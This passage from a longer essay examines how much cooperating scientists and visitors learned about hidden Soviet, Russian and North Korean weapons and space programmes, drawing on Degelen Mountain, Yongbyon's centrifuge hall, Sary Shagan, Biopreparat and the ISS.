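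Lindemuth says that in the late 1990s and early 2000s, scientists on the joint research projects could still visit Russia's closed weapons design laboratories while the Russian government was turning away almost every other American programme. He describes the evidence that Russian leaders preferred the research to other programmes as "anecdotal". If he is right, research partners may keep their access after auditors have lost theirs. The Russians gained money, experiments and standing from the research, so they had something to lose by ending it.

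But the research may also have survived because it was less threatening than the work on nuclear materials. Its participants came to measure magnetic fields, while the Americans who worked on nuclear materials wanted to know where the plutonium was and who could reach it. Continued access is less useful to a government if its scientists keep that access by avoiding the questions the government cares about most.

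### Degelen Mountain

Hecker did ask such questions about a former Soviet test site near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. *Plutonium Mountain* (Harrell and Hoffman, 2013) reconstructs what happened from interviews with American, Russian and Kazakh scientists and officials and from documents, many of which Hecker provided. The site is about the size of Belgium. The Soviet Union had conducted 456 nuclear tests there, including 209 in tunnels under a group of granite hills known as Degelen Mountain.

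Soviet scientists had also carried out 85 hydronuclear tests, which use ordinary explosives to crush a small amount of plutonium or uranium without setting off a significant nuclear blast. Such tests leave much of the material behind. American satellites had photographed some of this work for years. Trailers arrived at a remote spot, and after a test the crew scraped up the surrounding soil and put it in trenches. The photographs did not show what kind of tests these were.

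After the Soviet collapse, the United States spent $6 million closing 181 tunnels and 13 shafts so that nobody could use them for nuclear tests again. Many American officials thought this had also dealt with the danger from any nuclear material. But the Americans had agreed to formal access rules that strictly limited how far their teams could look inside, to 50 metres by one official's account. These rules kept them from finding the main problem, the plutonium, and the teams sealed the entrances without dealing with it.

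Danny Stillman, an intelligence specialist at Los Alamos, visited the area in 1995 and warned that thieves could probably recover plutonium from it. The warning had no immediate effect. When Hecker visited in April 1998, he found miles of trenches that only heavy machinery could have dug. He had expected men on camels pulling up copper cable. The scavengers had also drilled into a sealed tunnel from above to take its steel rails. Hecker estimated that the area might hold nearly 200 kilograms of plutonium, enough for at least a dozen bombs. On the same trip his hosts showed him an experimental reactor for a nuclear rocket engine, an underground complex that US analysts had taken for one of the most secret Soviet military sites.

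The Kazakhs did not know where the plutonium was, and Russia had told them very little. That July Hecker took his photographs to Arzamas-16. Ilkaev told him that Russia never wanted to go back to Semipalatinsk, partly because it feared having to pay for a clean-up. Hecker then showed him the photographs of the trenches. Ilkaev looked at them in silence, then said he would have someone talk to Hecker in the morning. The next day he introduced two scientists who had worked at the site, and one of them said that the hydronuclear tests were only part of what they had done there.

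At Chelyabinsk-70, the veteran weapons designer Boris Litvinov told him that scientists had blown up plutonium in shallow trenches and then bulldozed soil over it, because they thought nobody would ever go there. They had also used shallow holes for experiments on how plutonium behaves under pressure, and might have left whole pieces of metal in them. Some of the nuclear devices in the tunnels had failed to explode. Litvinov also described steel vessels the size of railway tank cars that had contained small explosions and were still at the site.

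Evgeny Avrorin, who had twice been the laboratory's scientific director, was less welcoming. "It sounds like intelligence to me," he said. Hecker denied it, but Avrorin's suspicion was reasonable, because the isotope mixture in Russian weapons plutonium was secret and the spectrometers that could confirm the presence of plutonium could also reveal that mixture. In 2000 scientists from Los Alamos and Arzamas-16 found a solution. The Americans could look at a spectrometer just long enough to see that plutonium was there, and then had to erase the readings at once and bury any samples.

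By then Hecker, Ilkaev and Kairat Kadyrzhanov, the head of Kazakhstan's nuclear physics institute, had signed a three-way agreement. The Americans would pay, the Russians would say what was in the ground, and the Kazakhs would do the fieldwork. None of the three governments formally told the International Atomic Energy Agency, although Kazakhstan was legally required to declare the plutonium. The Russians worried that an inventory would reveal their secrets, and the Americans thought the agency would slow the work and might leak information. According to US officials, Kazakhstan wanted to avoid the embarrassment of having undeclared plutonium. The partners called it "nuclear waste" in official documents.

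The agency's head of safeguards, Olli Heinonen, said he was briefed informally and found the approach reasonable. But the joint work kept the agency's inspectors out rather than just supplementing inspection. The partners left much of the material in the ground under concrete without a formal inventory, and the agency and Kazakhstan still have to decide whether it can safely stay there.

A funding gap stopped the work in 2001, and scavengers returned to one of the sites, and the half-built concrete cover showed them where to look. By October 2012, when scientists from the three countries unveiled a monument at the foot of the mountain, the operation had taken 17 years and cost $150 million.

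Russia also did not tell its partners about some of the most sensitive and dangerous locations, according to Pulitzer Center's *Kazakhstan* (2013), a summary by Harrell. It did not reveal until 2005, seven years after Hecker had shown Ilkaev the photographs, that up to 100 kilograms of additional plutonium was still unsecured. This was about half of Hecker's original estimate for the whole area. During those seven years, the Americans had good relations with the right people, and the two sides shared a task and a strong interest in preventing theft, but the Americans knew only that the site held at least as much plutonium as the Russians had described.

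Inspectors probably could not have done better at the start. The agency would have begun with a declaration from Kazakhstan, which did not know what it had, and would then have had to search an area the size of Belgium. Hecker compared doing this without Russian help to looking for a needle in a haystack. Personal ties clearly made it easier for him to get that help, since Ilkaev took a risk in pressing Moscow to cooperate.

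The Russians had other reasons to talk. The photographs showed that thieves were already digging. Ilkaev later told Hecker that Russia would still have preferred to stay away, but that the Americans and Kazakhs were going to do the work regardless, so his scientists might as well be there to protect Russian interests. He added that it was the right thing to do. Because the plutonium was in another country, Russia also could not simply block access to it. The case is therefore good evidence that scientists can disclose things inspectors would miss, but weaker evidence that they would disclose a secret on their own territory.

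### The halt in 2014

Lab-to-lab work had been shrinking for about a decade when both governments stopped authorising meetings in 2014. According to Hecker, the US was still willing to help secure Russia's nuclear complex but withheld approval for joint science and nuclear energy projects, while Russia wanted those projects but was no longer interested in American help with security.

Hecker argues that ending the cooperation was a mistake. He says the Russian nuclear complex in the 1990s was in the most dangerous situation in nuclear history, but there was no serious accident, no theft of a weapon and very little loss of material or expertise. He rejects the idea that the United States should have left Russia to deal with its own problems. He also thinks the two countries still need each other to prevent nuclear terrorism and the spread of nuclear weapons, and he cites the 2015 nuclear agreement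 with Iran as proof that they can cooperate despite their quarrels.

The absence of a disaster is weak evidence that the programme prevented one. Hecker himself said in 1996 that he had always seen little danger of Russian scientists leaving for Iraq or Iran, because they were patriots. Pilat thought people had exaggerated both that danger and the danger of theft. The case for the materials work is stronger, because the Americans saw unguarded uranium and then helped protect it.

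Hecker's defence of the programme also suggests a limit to what rivals can learn from such work. If the cooperation compromised neither country's secrets, as he maintains, it gave the Americans a much better idea of Russian people, procedures and problems, but presumably not of the weapons themselves.

### Doubts about Russian testing

American suspicions about secret Russian tests began before the halt. Senator Jon Kyl and other opponents of the test ban treaty argued that Russia believed the treaty allowed very small hydronuclear tests. The Arms Control Association, a US group that supports the treaty, replies that the Russian government told its parliament in 2000 that hydronuclear tests releasing fission energy "directly contradict" the treaty.

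After the contacts ended, the suspicions became an official charge. In May 2019 the director of the US Defense Intelligence Agency, Robert Ashley, said that Russia was probably not keeping to the zero-yield standard. In 2020 the State Department reported that some Russian experiments since 1996 had produced a nuclear yield. Russia denied this. Russia withdrew its ratification of the test ban treaty in 2023, and in 2025 President Trump said that Russia and China were both testing secretly. In 2026 the treaty was still not in force, so no government could use it to demand an inspection of Novaya Zemlya, the Russian test site in the Arctic.

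The State Department's charge goes back to 1996, when lab-to-lab work was flourishing, so the loss of contact alone cannot explain these doubts. If Russia did carry out forbidden experiments in those years, the American scientists visiting its laboratories either did not find out or could not settle the question. This is not surprising, because the projects that participants describe took place in laboratories and storage sites rather than on Novaya Zemlya, and Clinton's rules kept them away from weapon design.

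Experience at Degelen Mountain gives some reason to think that contact could help. The Americans had observed similar experiments there by satellite for years, but they fully understood them only after talking to the people who had done them. Those people, however, were describing old work at an abandoned site, and most of it had broken no agreement. A Russian scientist who described a forbidden test today would be admitting that his government had lied.

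Contact would probably be more useful if the accusation were false, because Russian scientists would then have a reason to help their American colleagues see why. Contact could also show whether Russia's designers feel they need to test. In 1995 Freedman was able to ask Ryabev directly what worried him about living without tests, and his answer was about people whom American scientists were then meeting regularly.

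## What the host chooses to show or hide

The case for joint work assumes that a host cannot easily stage what visiting scientists see or hide things from them. Most of the evidence on this comes from visits to secret sites rather than from joint work. Months of joint work would probably have revealed any secret that came out on a tour, and might also have revealed secrets that the host managed to hide from visitors.

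### Plutonium in a jar

At the end of 2002 North Korea expelled the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors. It then left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and announced that it had extracted plutonium from 8,000 spent fuel rods that the inspectors had been monitoring. The United States had cut off contact and could not check the claim. In January 2004 the North Koreans invited an unofficial American group to their nuclear complex at Yongbyon. John Lewis, a Stanford professor who had been holding unofficial talks with them since the 1980s, asked Hecker to join as the nuclear specialist.

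Hecker (2011) recalls in *Adventures in scientific nuclear diplomacy* that the North Koreans choreographed his visit so that he would conclude they had the bomb without seeing one. The state news agency later expressed hope that the trip would help the United States "drop its ambiguous view" of the country's nuclear work, according to *2004*, an online account of the visit by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies.

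Hecker could tell from the control room and the steam over the cooling tower that the reactor was running. At the storage pool, many of the fuel canisters were missing or open. When he asked about the closed ones, his hosts let him pick one at random and opened it under water. It was empty. The test was fair, much like an inspector's random sample, and convinced him that the rods were no longer in the pool. At the reprocessing plant, the engineers answered his questions about the chemistry very competently, but he could not confirm that they had put all 8,000 rods through it.

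When Siegfried Hecker still sounded doubtful, the North Koreans asked if he wanted to see their "product" and brought a sealed glass jar to a conference room. They told him it held 200 grams of plutonium metal, scrap from a recent casting. The jar was heavy and, despite the cold building, slightly warm, as expected of plutonium, which gives off heat as it decays. A Geiger counter registered radioactivity. A few simple tests would have settled whether the metal was plutonium, but he could not do them there. Even a positive result would not have shown how much more the North Koreans had.

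Hecker told his North Korean hosts he had seen nothing that let him judge whether they could build a nuclear weapon. He asked to meet people who could discuss the question, and on the last evening an official replied that there was no time. Back in Washington, he reported that the United States had to assume North Korea could make a rudimentary bomb. North Korea tested its first nuclear device in 2006.

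During the same visit the vice foreign minister categorically denied that his country had a programme to enrich uranium, the other route to a bomb. Officials and technical specialists had gone to great trouble to prove the country's plutonium capability, but they hid its enrichment programme, repeating the denial throughout Hecker's six trips before November 2010.

Hecker learned more on repeat visits. In August 2007 the North Koreans let him into the plutonium laboratory, which they had kept closed to him in 2004. It would not have passed the safety rules at Los Alamos. Seeing it allowed him to make a good assessment of how much plutonium work the North Koreans could do, and he came away convinced that they were prepared to stop that work.

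### The centrifuge hall

On 12 November 2010, officials at Yongbyon led Hecker, Lewis and Robert Carlin, a former State Department analyst, to observation windows overlooking a modern plant full of centrifuges. Centrifuges spin uranium gas to concentrate the isotope uranium-235, to about 3.5% for the kind of reactor North Korea was starting to build, or to about 90% for a bomb. Hecker had expected to see a few dozen. He had been inside the same building in February 2008, when it was a fuel-rod workshop. The North Koreans had since gutted it and installed the plant, apparently without anyone outside noticing, even though foreign analysts watched the site by satellite.

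The chief process engineer said that he had not wanted to show them the plant but that his superiors had made him do it. He hurried the visitors along, volunteered nothing and did not let them take photographs. Hecker (2010), in *A Return Trip to North Korea's Yongbyon Nuclear Complex*, separated what the visitors heard from what they could check:

| The engineer's claim | What the visitors could judge | What they could not check |
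|---|---|---|
| The plant had 2,000 centrifuges. | They saw well over a thousand casings, in rows the length of two halls. | The exact number, and what was inside the casings |
| The centrifuges were already running. | Nothing they saw contradicted this. | Whether it was true |
| The plant could do 8,000 units of separation work a year, enough for up to 40 kg of bomb-grade uranium. | The figure was plausible for steel rotors, and the engineer said the rotors contained iron. | The rotor material. With aluminium rotors the capacity would be about a quarter of the claim. |
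| The plant made reactor fuel. | Its capacity suited the small reactor under construction nearby. | What it would make after they left |
| North Koreans had built it since April 2009 from domestic parts. | Hecker did not believe the date. | Where the parts came from |

The last claim revealed more than the hosts may have intended. Hecker (2010), in *What I Found in North Korea*, argued that nobody could build 2,000 centrifuges and get them working together in 19 months. He thought the North Koreans had probably spent years getting them to work elsewhere before moving them. If they had wanted only bomb fuel, they could have left the machines where they were, so the hall at Yongbyon probably did make reactor fuel. But another site must have existed, and he considered it "highly likely" that the country also had a covert plant that could make bomb fuel. He warned that such a plant would be hard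 to find, since nobody had found the one at Yongbyon.

The visit also corrected his earlier estimate. In an interview in *Visiting North Korea* (Guinnessy, 2011), he said he had been right that North Korea had been working on enrichment for decades, but wrong that it was still at the research stage.

Analysts then argued for years about where another plant might be. The Diplomat's *Revealing Kangson, North Korea's First Covert Uranium Enrichment Site* (2018) pointed to a large hall just outside Pyongyang that was under construction by April 2002. Snow did not settle on its roof in winter, which suggested a source of heat inside. A US intelligence source told the magazine that American analysts had noticed the construction in 2007 but did not suspect a nuclear role until 2010. 38 North's *New Evidence Suggests Kangson Is Not a Uranium Enrichment Plant* (2020) argued that the site lacked the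 usual supporting infrastructure and looked more like a factory for centrifuge parts.

In September 2024 North Korean state media published photographs of Kim Jong Un in a centrifuge hall. NK Pro's *North Korea appears to confirm existence of second uranium enrichment plant* (2024) identified the site as probably Kangson. In 38 North's *A Closer Look at North Korea's Enrichment Capabilities and What It Means* (2024), Carlin and Hecker said only that it was not the hall they had seen and was almost certainly outside Yongbyon. They still did not know how many enrichment plants the country had.

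By June 2026, International Atomic Energy Agency head Rafael Grossi was describing enrichment plants in operation at both Kangson and Yongbyon, according to Davenport's *North Korea Unveils New Enrichment Facility* (2026). Kim had just shown another plant without revealing its location, and the agency matched its layout to a new building at Yongbyon that it had been monitoring by satellite. The Korea Times' *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (2026) adds a suspected site at Kusong. In 2025, a South Korean minister had counted four operating plants, according to ABC News' *North Korea is expanding its original uranium enrichment facility* (2026).

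Hecker's warning seems to have been right. But the evidence for other plants has come mainly from satellites, intelligence sources and Kim's publicity, because the agency has had no inspectors in North Korea since 2009.

### The odds of a second plant

A small calculation shows why a tour is so much better at confirming the plant on display than at ruling out another. Suppose a visitor initially thinks there is a 30% chance that the host has a second, hidden plant. The visitor then tours the first plant and sees no sign of a second. A host with no second plant would certainly have produced this result. A host with one would have produced it 95% of the time, because hiding it requires only leaving it off the itinerary. Bayes' rule gives

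P(second plant, after the tour) = (0.30 × 0.95) / (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 1.00) ≈ 0.29

The visitor has travelled a long way to lower the estimate from 30% to about 29%.

Suppose the same visitor had put the chance of a large plant at the first site at only 10%. Filling a hall with 2,000 fake centrifuges would be expensive and risky in front of an expert, so the sight might be 99 times as likely if the plant is real. The tour would then multiply the odds of a real plant by 99, compared with 0.95 for the other set of odds, and raise them from 1:9 to 99:9, a probability of about 92%.

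The calculation uses only the fact that the tour took place, but what Hecker saw at Yongbyon was more informative. Such an advanced plant, built so quickly, was a sign of earlier work elsewhere. If such a sight were three times as likely with a second site as without one, it would raise the 30% probability to about 56%. The factor of three is invented, but an increase is consistent with Hecker's reasoning. A specialist can therefore learn about a hidden site from a visible one, though this was possible only because the host showed a finished plant and told an implausible story about it. A more careful host might have shown only a few dozen centrifuges, leaving visitors with no more chance of finding the covert plant than inspectors have of finding an undeclared building by sampling declared ones.

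### The laser at Sary Shagan

In 1985 the US defense and state departments published a drawing of Sary Shagan, a Soviet missile-defence test range in Kazakhstan, with a powerful laser beam rising from one of its buildings. They wrote that the lasers there could already be used against satellites, and possibly against ballistic missiles in the future. In this case the Soviet hosts wanted to prove that the lasers were weak.

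Evgeny Velikhov, the physicist behind the seismic stations and the Black Sea experiment, suggested letting Americans visit the complex. His *Reference note* to the Communist Party's Central Committee repeated the official position that the complex only tracked satellites and had thousands of times too little power to destroy them. The National Security Archive, which published the Soviet papers, dates his proposal to 7 February 1987. The staff paper *On the proposal of comrade Y. P. Velikhov* says he wanted Gorbachev to issue the invitation in a speech nine days later. The Americans did not visit until July 1989.

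The ten visitors included three congressmen, two reporters, Cochran and the Princeton physicist Frank von Hippel. Moscow confirmed the visit only after they had reached the Soviet Union, so they had not brought a laser expert. They had only about three hours at the site. Von Hippel wrote, in a report printed with Velikhov's *Science and Scientists for a Nuclear-Weapon-Free World*, that they had expected something comparable to a 2-megawatt American laser in New Mexico. They found 19 small ruby lasers with a combined average power of about 100 watts, and a carbon dioxide laser with a stated power of 20 kilowatts. Only 5–10% of the larger laser's output reached the mirrors that aimed the beam, so it delivered at most a thousandth of the power they had expected.

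Nobody measured the laser's power, reported as 20 kilowatts. *Sary Shagan and Kyshtym* (Cochran, Paine and von Hippel, 1989) bases its fact sheets on the hosts' briefings and what the group could see. But the equipment made a much higher figure unlikely. The laser was about the size of a 25-kilowatt model sold by an American company. The mirrors were uncooled and open to the air, and in a powerful beam any dust on them would have burned through the reflective coating. A beam from a hidden laser could have reached the aiming mirrors only via one uncooled mirror 30 centimetres across.

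A beam also spreads with distance, by an angle of at least about 1.22λ/*D* on each side, where λ is its wavelength and *D* is the width of the opening it leaves through. For this laser, λ was 10.6 micrometres and *D* at most 30 centimetres, so after 500 kilometres the beam would have been about 43 metres across. Even the full 20 kilowatts, spread over that area, would come to roughly 14 watts per square metre, about 1% of the strength of sunlight. Von Hippel concluded that the site would be useless against satellites.

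About a kilometre away, the hosts showed the group a huge, empty room, mostly underground, with heavy blast doors. They said that designers had planned around 1970 to install a high-powered laser there, driven by explosive generators of the kind Pavlovskii worked on, but had abandoned the project early. The American suspicions therefore had some basis, because the Soviet Union had wanted such a weapon even if it did not have one here.

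A Pentagon spokesman told the Los Angeles Times that the department's estimate had not changed and that the visitors' videotape confirmed it (*Soviet 'Star Wars' Laser Facility Still Poses Threat, Pentagon Says*, 1989). That year the Pentagon was asking for $94.5 million for its own anti-satellite work, and it cited the Soviet threat as a reason. Frank Gaffney, a former Pentagon official, complained that the visitors had drawn conclusions from a "snapshot" of one part of a much larger capability.

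Gaffney's objection was better than the Pentagon's. The visitors had strong physical evidence about the laser they saw and almost none about lasers elsewhere. After the visitors got home, CIA analysts told them that Sary Shagan might also have a "facility B", and American suspicion shifted to that facility and to another site in the mountains near Afghanistan. A host with nothing to hide can open one building after another and still not satisfy a determined sceptic.

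In return, the Soviets toured an American laser site in California that December, and officials presented the tour as a sign that the two countries could arrange reciprocal inspections under a future treaty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Officials Arrive to Tour Laser Facility*.

### Soviet biological institutes

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans such weapons but provides for no routine inspections. The Soviet Union joined it and then greatly expanded its biological weapons programme. Much of the work took place in institutes under Biopreparat, an organisation that ostensibly developed vaccines and other medical products. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas describe the arrangement in their history *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012).

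The institutes did some real civilian research, which made the cover convincing. A visitor would expect to find skilled microbiologists and a modern laboratory at a vaccine institute. Managers gave their staff layers of cover stories, known as legends, so many employees did not know the full purpose of their work and could not have revealed it to a foreign colleague. The programme also had a respected scientific patron in Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist well known abroad and a vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, who had helped persuade the leadership to apply the new genetics to weapons.

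Scientific meetings sometimes spread the official story. In 1988, Soviet medical officials travelled to the United States and told American scientists that a 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk had come from contaminated meat. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist and leading authority on biological weapons, found the account plausible.

Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme from a defector. In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, travelled to France on business and contacted the British. He described a programme far bigger than Western intelligence had suspected. Foreign contact had helped indirectly, by giving him a way out of the country.

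Under pressure from Britain and the United States, the Soviet Union let a team from both countries visit four institutes in January 1991. Ken Alibek, then deputy head of Biopreparat, helped prepare for the visit. His memoir *Biohazard* (1999) describes a plan to clean up the sites beforehand and use up the visitors' time with speeches, long meals and drink. In one dark test chamber, the hosts said the light was not working and objected when a British visitor took out a torch. The visitors left convinced that the programme was offensive, but they already knew from Pasechnik what to look for. Without him, the visit would probably not have happened, and visitors might have mistaken the same evasions for bad manners and poor maintenance.

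Alibek went on the return visit to American sites that December. He had believed that the United States had a secret programme like his own, but what he saw persuaded him that it had given its programme up long before. By his account, his superiors still wanted a report saying the opposite. He left Russia for the United States in 1992 and became the second crucial source on the Soviet programme. He was right about the American programme, but four tours could not have proved it, for the reason given in the calculation above. He was judging from decay and disuse at the places where a programme would most likely have been.

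In September 1992 Russia, Britain and the United States agreed on further visits to civilian sites, which took place over the next two years. The arrangement broke down before the visitors could enter Russia's main military biological laboratories.

### Motives for showing and hiding

*Conceal or Reveal?* (Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Austin Long, 2020) examines when governments disclose secret military capabilities that lose some of their value once a rival knows about them. Revealing one may deter the rival or improve the owner's bargaining position in peacetime, but it also helps the rival prepare a countermeasure, which reduces the owner's advantage in war. Green and Long argue that a government is more willing to reveal a capability if it has substitutes or if the rival can do little to counter it, and has most reason to hide one that is hard to replace and easy to counter.

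North Korea's behaviour fits this well. A deterrent works only if the other side believes in it, and by 2004 Washington could do little about the plutonium North Korea had already extracted. A covert plant is more vulnerable, because a rival that knows its location can bomb it or demand its closure. Kim now publishes photographs of his centrifuge halls without disclosing where they are.

If Green and Long are right, visitors see a biased sample. The host often has the most reason to leave out the capabilities that would surprise visitors most, much as an AI company might demonstrate its public model but not a stronger, unreleased one.

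The theory explains the biological programme less well. The Soviets had to hide it mainly because it was illegal, whatever countermeasures a rival might have taken. The theory also does not explain Sary Shagan, where the hosts revealed a weakness. They hoped to undercut the American argument for space weapons, and they lost little by showing a feeble laser. On the same trip, officials at the Kyshtym plutonium complex in the Urals told the visitors that the plant had discharged highly radioactive waste into a small lake. They also said they would soon close its three remaining reactors, which made Soviet restraint look more credible. But they would not give the number or location of the country's heavy-water reactors.

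A host can exaggerate and understate in the same claim. The North Koreans claimed to have built the centrifuge hall unaided in 19 months, which made them look faster and more self-reliant than they probably were. The claim also concealed how long they had been enriching uranium. Disclosing that would have meant admitting they had broken earlier agreements.

### What longer work might have added

More time would easily have closed some of these gaps. A laser specialist with a power meter could have checked the stated 20 kilowatts by measurement, as the British did with the temperature of T-3. Hecker could have used a small spectrometer to identify the metal in the jar in an afternoon.

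More time at the same site would have helped much less in finding another one. If the initial estimate was a 30% chance that a second plant existed, and months of joint work had a 40% chance of exposing such a plant, finding nothing would lower the estimate to about 20%. Lowering it to 5% would require about an 88% chance of exposing the plant. Joint work might reach that figure if the same engineers moved between the two sites and talked freely, but a government with a plant to hide would try to prevent both.

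Yongbyon offers a partial test. From late 2007 until April 2009, American technicians rotated through the site while North Korean staff disabled the plutonium facilities under an international agreement. This was much closer to joint work than Hecker's tours. The Americans saw the plutonium complex at close range for well over a year, yet the centrifuge plant revealed in 2010 still came as a shock. If Hecker is right, its machines were probably already running or being assembled elsewhere. Stanford researchers also worked with North Koreans on a tuberculosis laboratory, which was useful but had no bearing on uranium.

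Longer work did overturn a false story about the Sverdlovsk outbreak. Meselson took a team to the city in 1992 and 1993, where they interviewed victims' families and worked with Russian pathologists who had kept tissue samples and autopsy notes. The team mapped where the victims had been at the likely time of exposure and found that most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of a military compound. Meselson, Jeanne Guillemin and colleagues published the map in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994). The map ruled out contaminated meat as the cause, an explanation Meselson had once found plausible.

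By then, however, President Yeltsin had already blamed the military, and the state that had enforced the cover story no longer existed. The pathologists had preserved their evidence for 13 years before they could safely share it with Americans. As at Degelen Mountain, foreign scientists learned an old secret from local colleagues once it was less dangerous to disclose.

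## The International Space Station and ITER

A host can choose what to show on a tour and usually the task for a joint experiment, but it has less control over what it reveals when its hardware becomes part of a machine that both sides depend on. The parts have to fit together, so the engineers need each other's dimensions, voltages and loads. A bad part can wreck the machine or kill the people inside it, so the partners also want to know how each part might fail.

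The International Space Station has a Russian segment and a US segment, and it needs at least one American and one Russian on board at all times. ITER is an experimental fusion reactor that China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States are building in southern France. Several members make the same components, which have to pass the same tests, so their industries can be compared directly.

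### Apollo–Soyuz

An American Apollo spacecraft and a Soviet Soyuz docked in orbit on 17 July 1975. NASA and its Soviet partners wanted to test whether their rendezvous and docking systems could work together. Older docking gear had a probe on one ship and a cone on the other. For this flight, the engineers designed a ring that could serve as either half. Each country built its own version, and the two sides tested scale models together, then full-size hardware. If either side had exaggerated how precisely it could make a latch, these tests would probably have exposed it.

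The air in the cabins was harder to match. Apollo used almost pure oxygen at about a third of sea-level pressure, and Soyuz used ordinary air at full pressure, so a cosmonaut who went straight into Apollo risked decompression sickness. The Americans built an airlock to go between the ships. The Soviets agreed to lower the pressure in Soyuz to about two thirds of normal while the ships were docked, and developed a fire-resistant fabric for the clothes their crew would wear in Apollo's oxygen. American engineers could therefore watch their counterparts modify a working spacecraft to a deadline.

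The partners also wrote joint safety assessments to identify possible problems, according to NASA's history of the project, *The Partnership*. Two Soviet accidents gave NASA good reason to ask questions. In June 1971, three cosmonauts died when a valve opened and let the air out of Soyuz 11, and the Soviets explained the accident to the Americans. In April 1975, a Soyuz rocket failed on its way to orbit, and the crew came down in the Altai mountains. The Soviets told NASA within about two days and said the rocket was an older model than the one for the joint flight.

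These discussions showed the Americans how differently the Soviets thought about failure. If an instrument broke on an American ship, the crew switched to a spare and tried to continue. Soyuz had fewer spares, and its crew would normally come home. Soyuz also relied less on its pilots than the American ship did. According to the NASA history, such differences made communication a bigger problem than technology.

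The Soviets were less forthcoming about subjects that did not affect the joint flight. On 27 August 1974, the day after Soyuz 15 launched, the American technical director, Glynn Lunney, discussed the mission with his Soviet counterpart, Konstantin Bushuyev, in one of their regular telephone calls. According to NASA, Bushuyev said that it was a test of automatic docking and had nothing to do with the joint project. Automatic docking was part of the mission, but Bushuyev left out the part that would have interested the Pentagon. The crew had tried and failed to reach Salyut 3, a military space station that carried reconnaissance cameras and a cannon.

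The Soviets also hid their attempt to land on the Moon. Their N1 rocket failed for the fourth time in November 1972, six months after the two governments agreed on the joint flight, and they cancelled the programme while the working groups were still meeting. Moscow did not properly acknowledge the programme until 1989, when visiting American professors saw a Soviet lunar lander at a Moscow institute. US intelligence had known about the rocket for years from its own satellite photographs. *U.S. Intelligence and the Soviet Space Program* (Richelson, 2015) uses declassified records to document how US intelligence followed Soviet space work.

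The partners could also learn from each other's questions. After a 1972 meeting of the joint working group on space biology and medicine, the CIA reported on Soviet interest in NASA's spacesuits, according to the National Security Archive (2021). The interest was natural because the Soyuz 11 crew had not been wearing pressure suits, but it also suggested where Soviet engineers thought they could learn something. The same report shows that Washington worried about what it might give away. By 1984, the CIA had devoted a whole intelligence estimate to that worry, *Potential for the Transfer of US Space Technology to the Soviet Union* (1984).

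### Shuttle–Mir

Between 1995 and 1998, seven American astronauts lived on the Russian space station Mir for a total of almost 1,000 days. The space shuttle docked with Mir nine times, using a Russian-built mechanism developed from the one on Apollo–Soyuz.

All nine dockings succeeded. If the chance of failure on each attempt is *p*, the chance of nine successes is (1 − *p*)⁹, which is 5% when *p* is about 28%. The flights alone therefore could not rule out a mechanism that failed one time in four. NASA could be much more confident because its engineers had also seen the design and the ground tests.

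The accidents revealed more. On 23 February 1997 an oxygen-generating canister caught fire, and the flames blocked the way to one of the two Soyuz capsules that the six people on board would have needed to escape. Early official accounts said the fire lasted about 90 seconds, but Jerry Linenger, the American on board, later put it at about 14 minutes. His first breathing mask had not worked, and the crew had struggled to free some of the fire extinguishers from the wall. NASA's managers heard about the fire only hours later, so without Linenger they might have had to rely on the Russian account.

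The second accident came from an attempt to save money. Russia's automatic docking system was made in Ukraine and had become expensive, so managers wanted to see whether cosmonauts could dock cargo ships by remote control. In a test that March, Vasily Tsibliyev lost his television picture and the cargo ship flew past Mir. He tried again on 25 June, and a ship of about seven tonnes hit and punctured the Spektr module.

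Air began to escape, and cables running through the open hatch stopped the crew from closing it. Alexander Lazutkin and the American Michael Foale cleared the cables, and the crew sealed off the module. But Mir lost almost half its power and began to tumble. Foale estimated how fast it was spinning by holding his thumb up against the stars, and the crew used the docked Soyuz's engines to help steady the station.

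A successful demonstration gives a lower bound on what a system can do. An accident gives evidence of the system's limits, and a host is very unlikely to stage one. From the accidents on Mir in 1997, NASA learned that Russian managers would repeat a risky test after a near miss and that Mir's crew could not close a hatch quickly in an emergency. It also learned that Russian crews and controllers could keep a damaged, 11-year-old station running, which was at least as impressive as a smooth docking. After outside reviews, NASA sent two more astronauts to Mir over objections in Congress.

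Spektr had begun as a military module for missile-detection experiments. Russia ran out of money for it, and NASA helped pay to finish it as a civilian laboratory. Foale had been sleeping there, surrounded by American equipment. By living in it, the Americans could learn how well the Russians built a module, but not how well the missile sensors would have worked.

### Building the space station

The first piece of the International Space Station, Zarya, reached orbit in November 1998. A Moscow factory that had long built missiles made it under an American contract. The next Russian piece, Zvezda, held the living quarters and main engines, and the partners could not put a permanent crew on board without it. It arrived in July 2000, more than two years late, because the Russian government had not paid its contractors. NASA was worried enough to prepare a substitute for some of Zvezda's functions.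 The delay showed Washington how poor the Russian space industry had become, at least as well as most intelligence reports could have.

Shared safety rules also exposed technical weaknesses. In 2000 the US General Accounting Office, Congress's audit agency, reported that the Russian modules fell short on noise and on shielding against space debris, and raised concerns that some of their equipment might not survive a loss of air pressure. NASA temporarily accepted some of these risks to keep construction going. Its engineers knew about the problems because they had to decide whether their own crews could live in the modules.

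From 2011 to 2020, American astronauts could reach the station only on Soyuz, so NASA had a strong interest in every Russian launch. On 11 October 2018, a Soyuz rocket carrying the American Nick Hague and his crewmate Alexei Ovchinin failed two minutes after launch, but both men landed safely. Three weeks later, Russian investigators announced that workers had damaged a sensor while assembling the rocket, and showed how this had prevented one booster from separating cleanly. An American flew on the next crewed Soyuz in December.

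A different Soyuz had sprung a small leak that summer while docked at the station. On 30 August the crew traced it to a two-millimetre hole in the spacecraft's wall and plugged the hole with epoxy. The hole looked drilled. Dmitry Rogozin, the head of the Russian space agency Roscosmos, raised the possibility of sabotage in orbit, and Russian investigators later ruled out a manufacturing defect. NASA pointed out in a statement that ruling out a defect did not mean somebody had made the hole deliberately (Reisinger, 2018, *NASA Issues Statement on Small ISS Leak Causing Problems With Russia*).

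In December two cosmonauts cut through the Soyuz's outer insulation to examine the hole. The damaged section burned up on the way home, as that part of the spacecraft always does. In September 2019 Rogozin said that Roscosmos knew what had happened but would not disclose it. In 2021 the Russian news agency TASS published anonymous claims that an American astronaut had drilled the hole, which NASA rejected.

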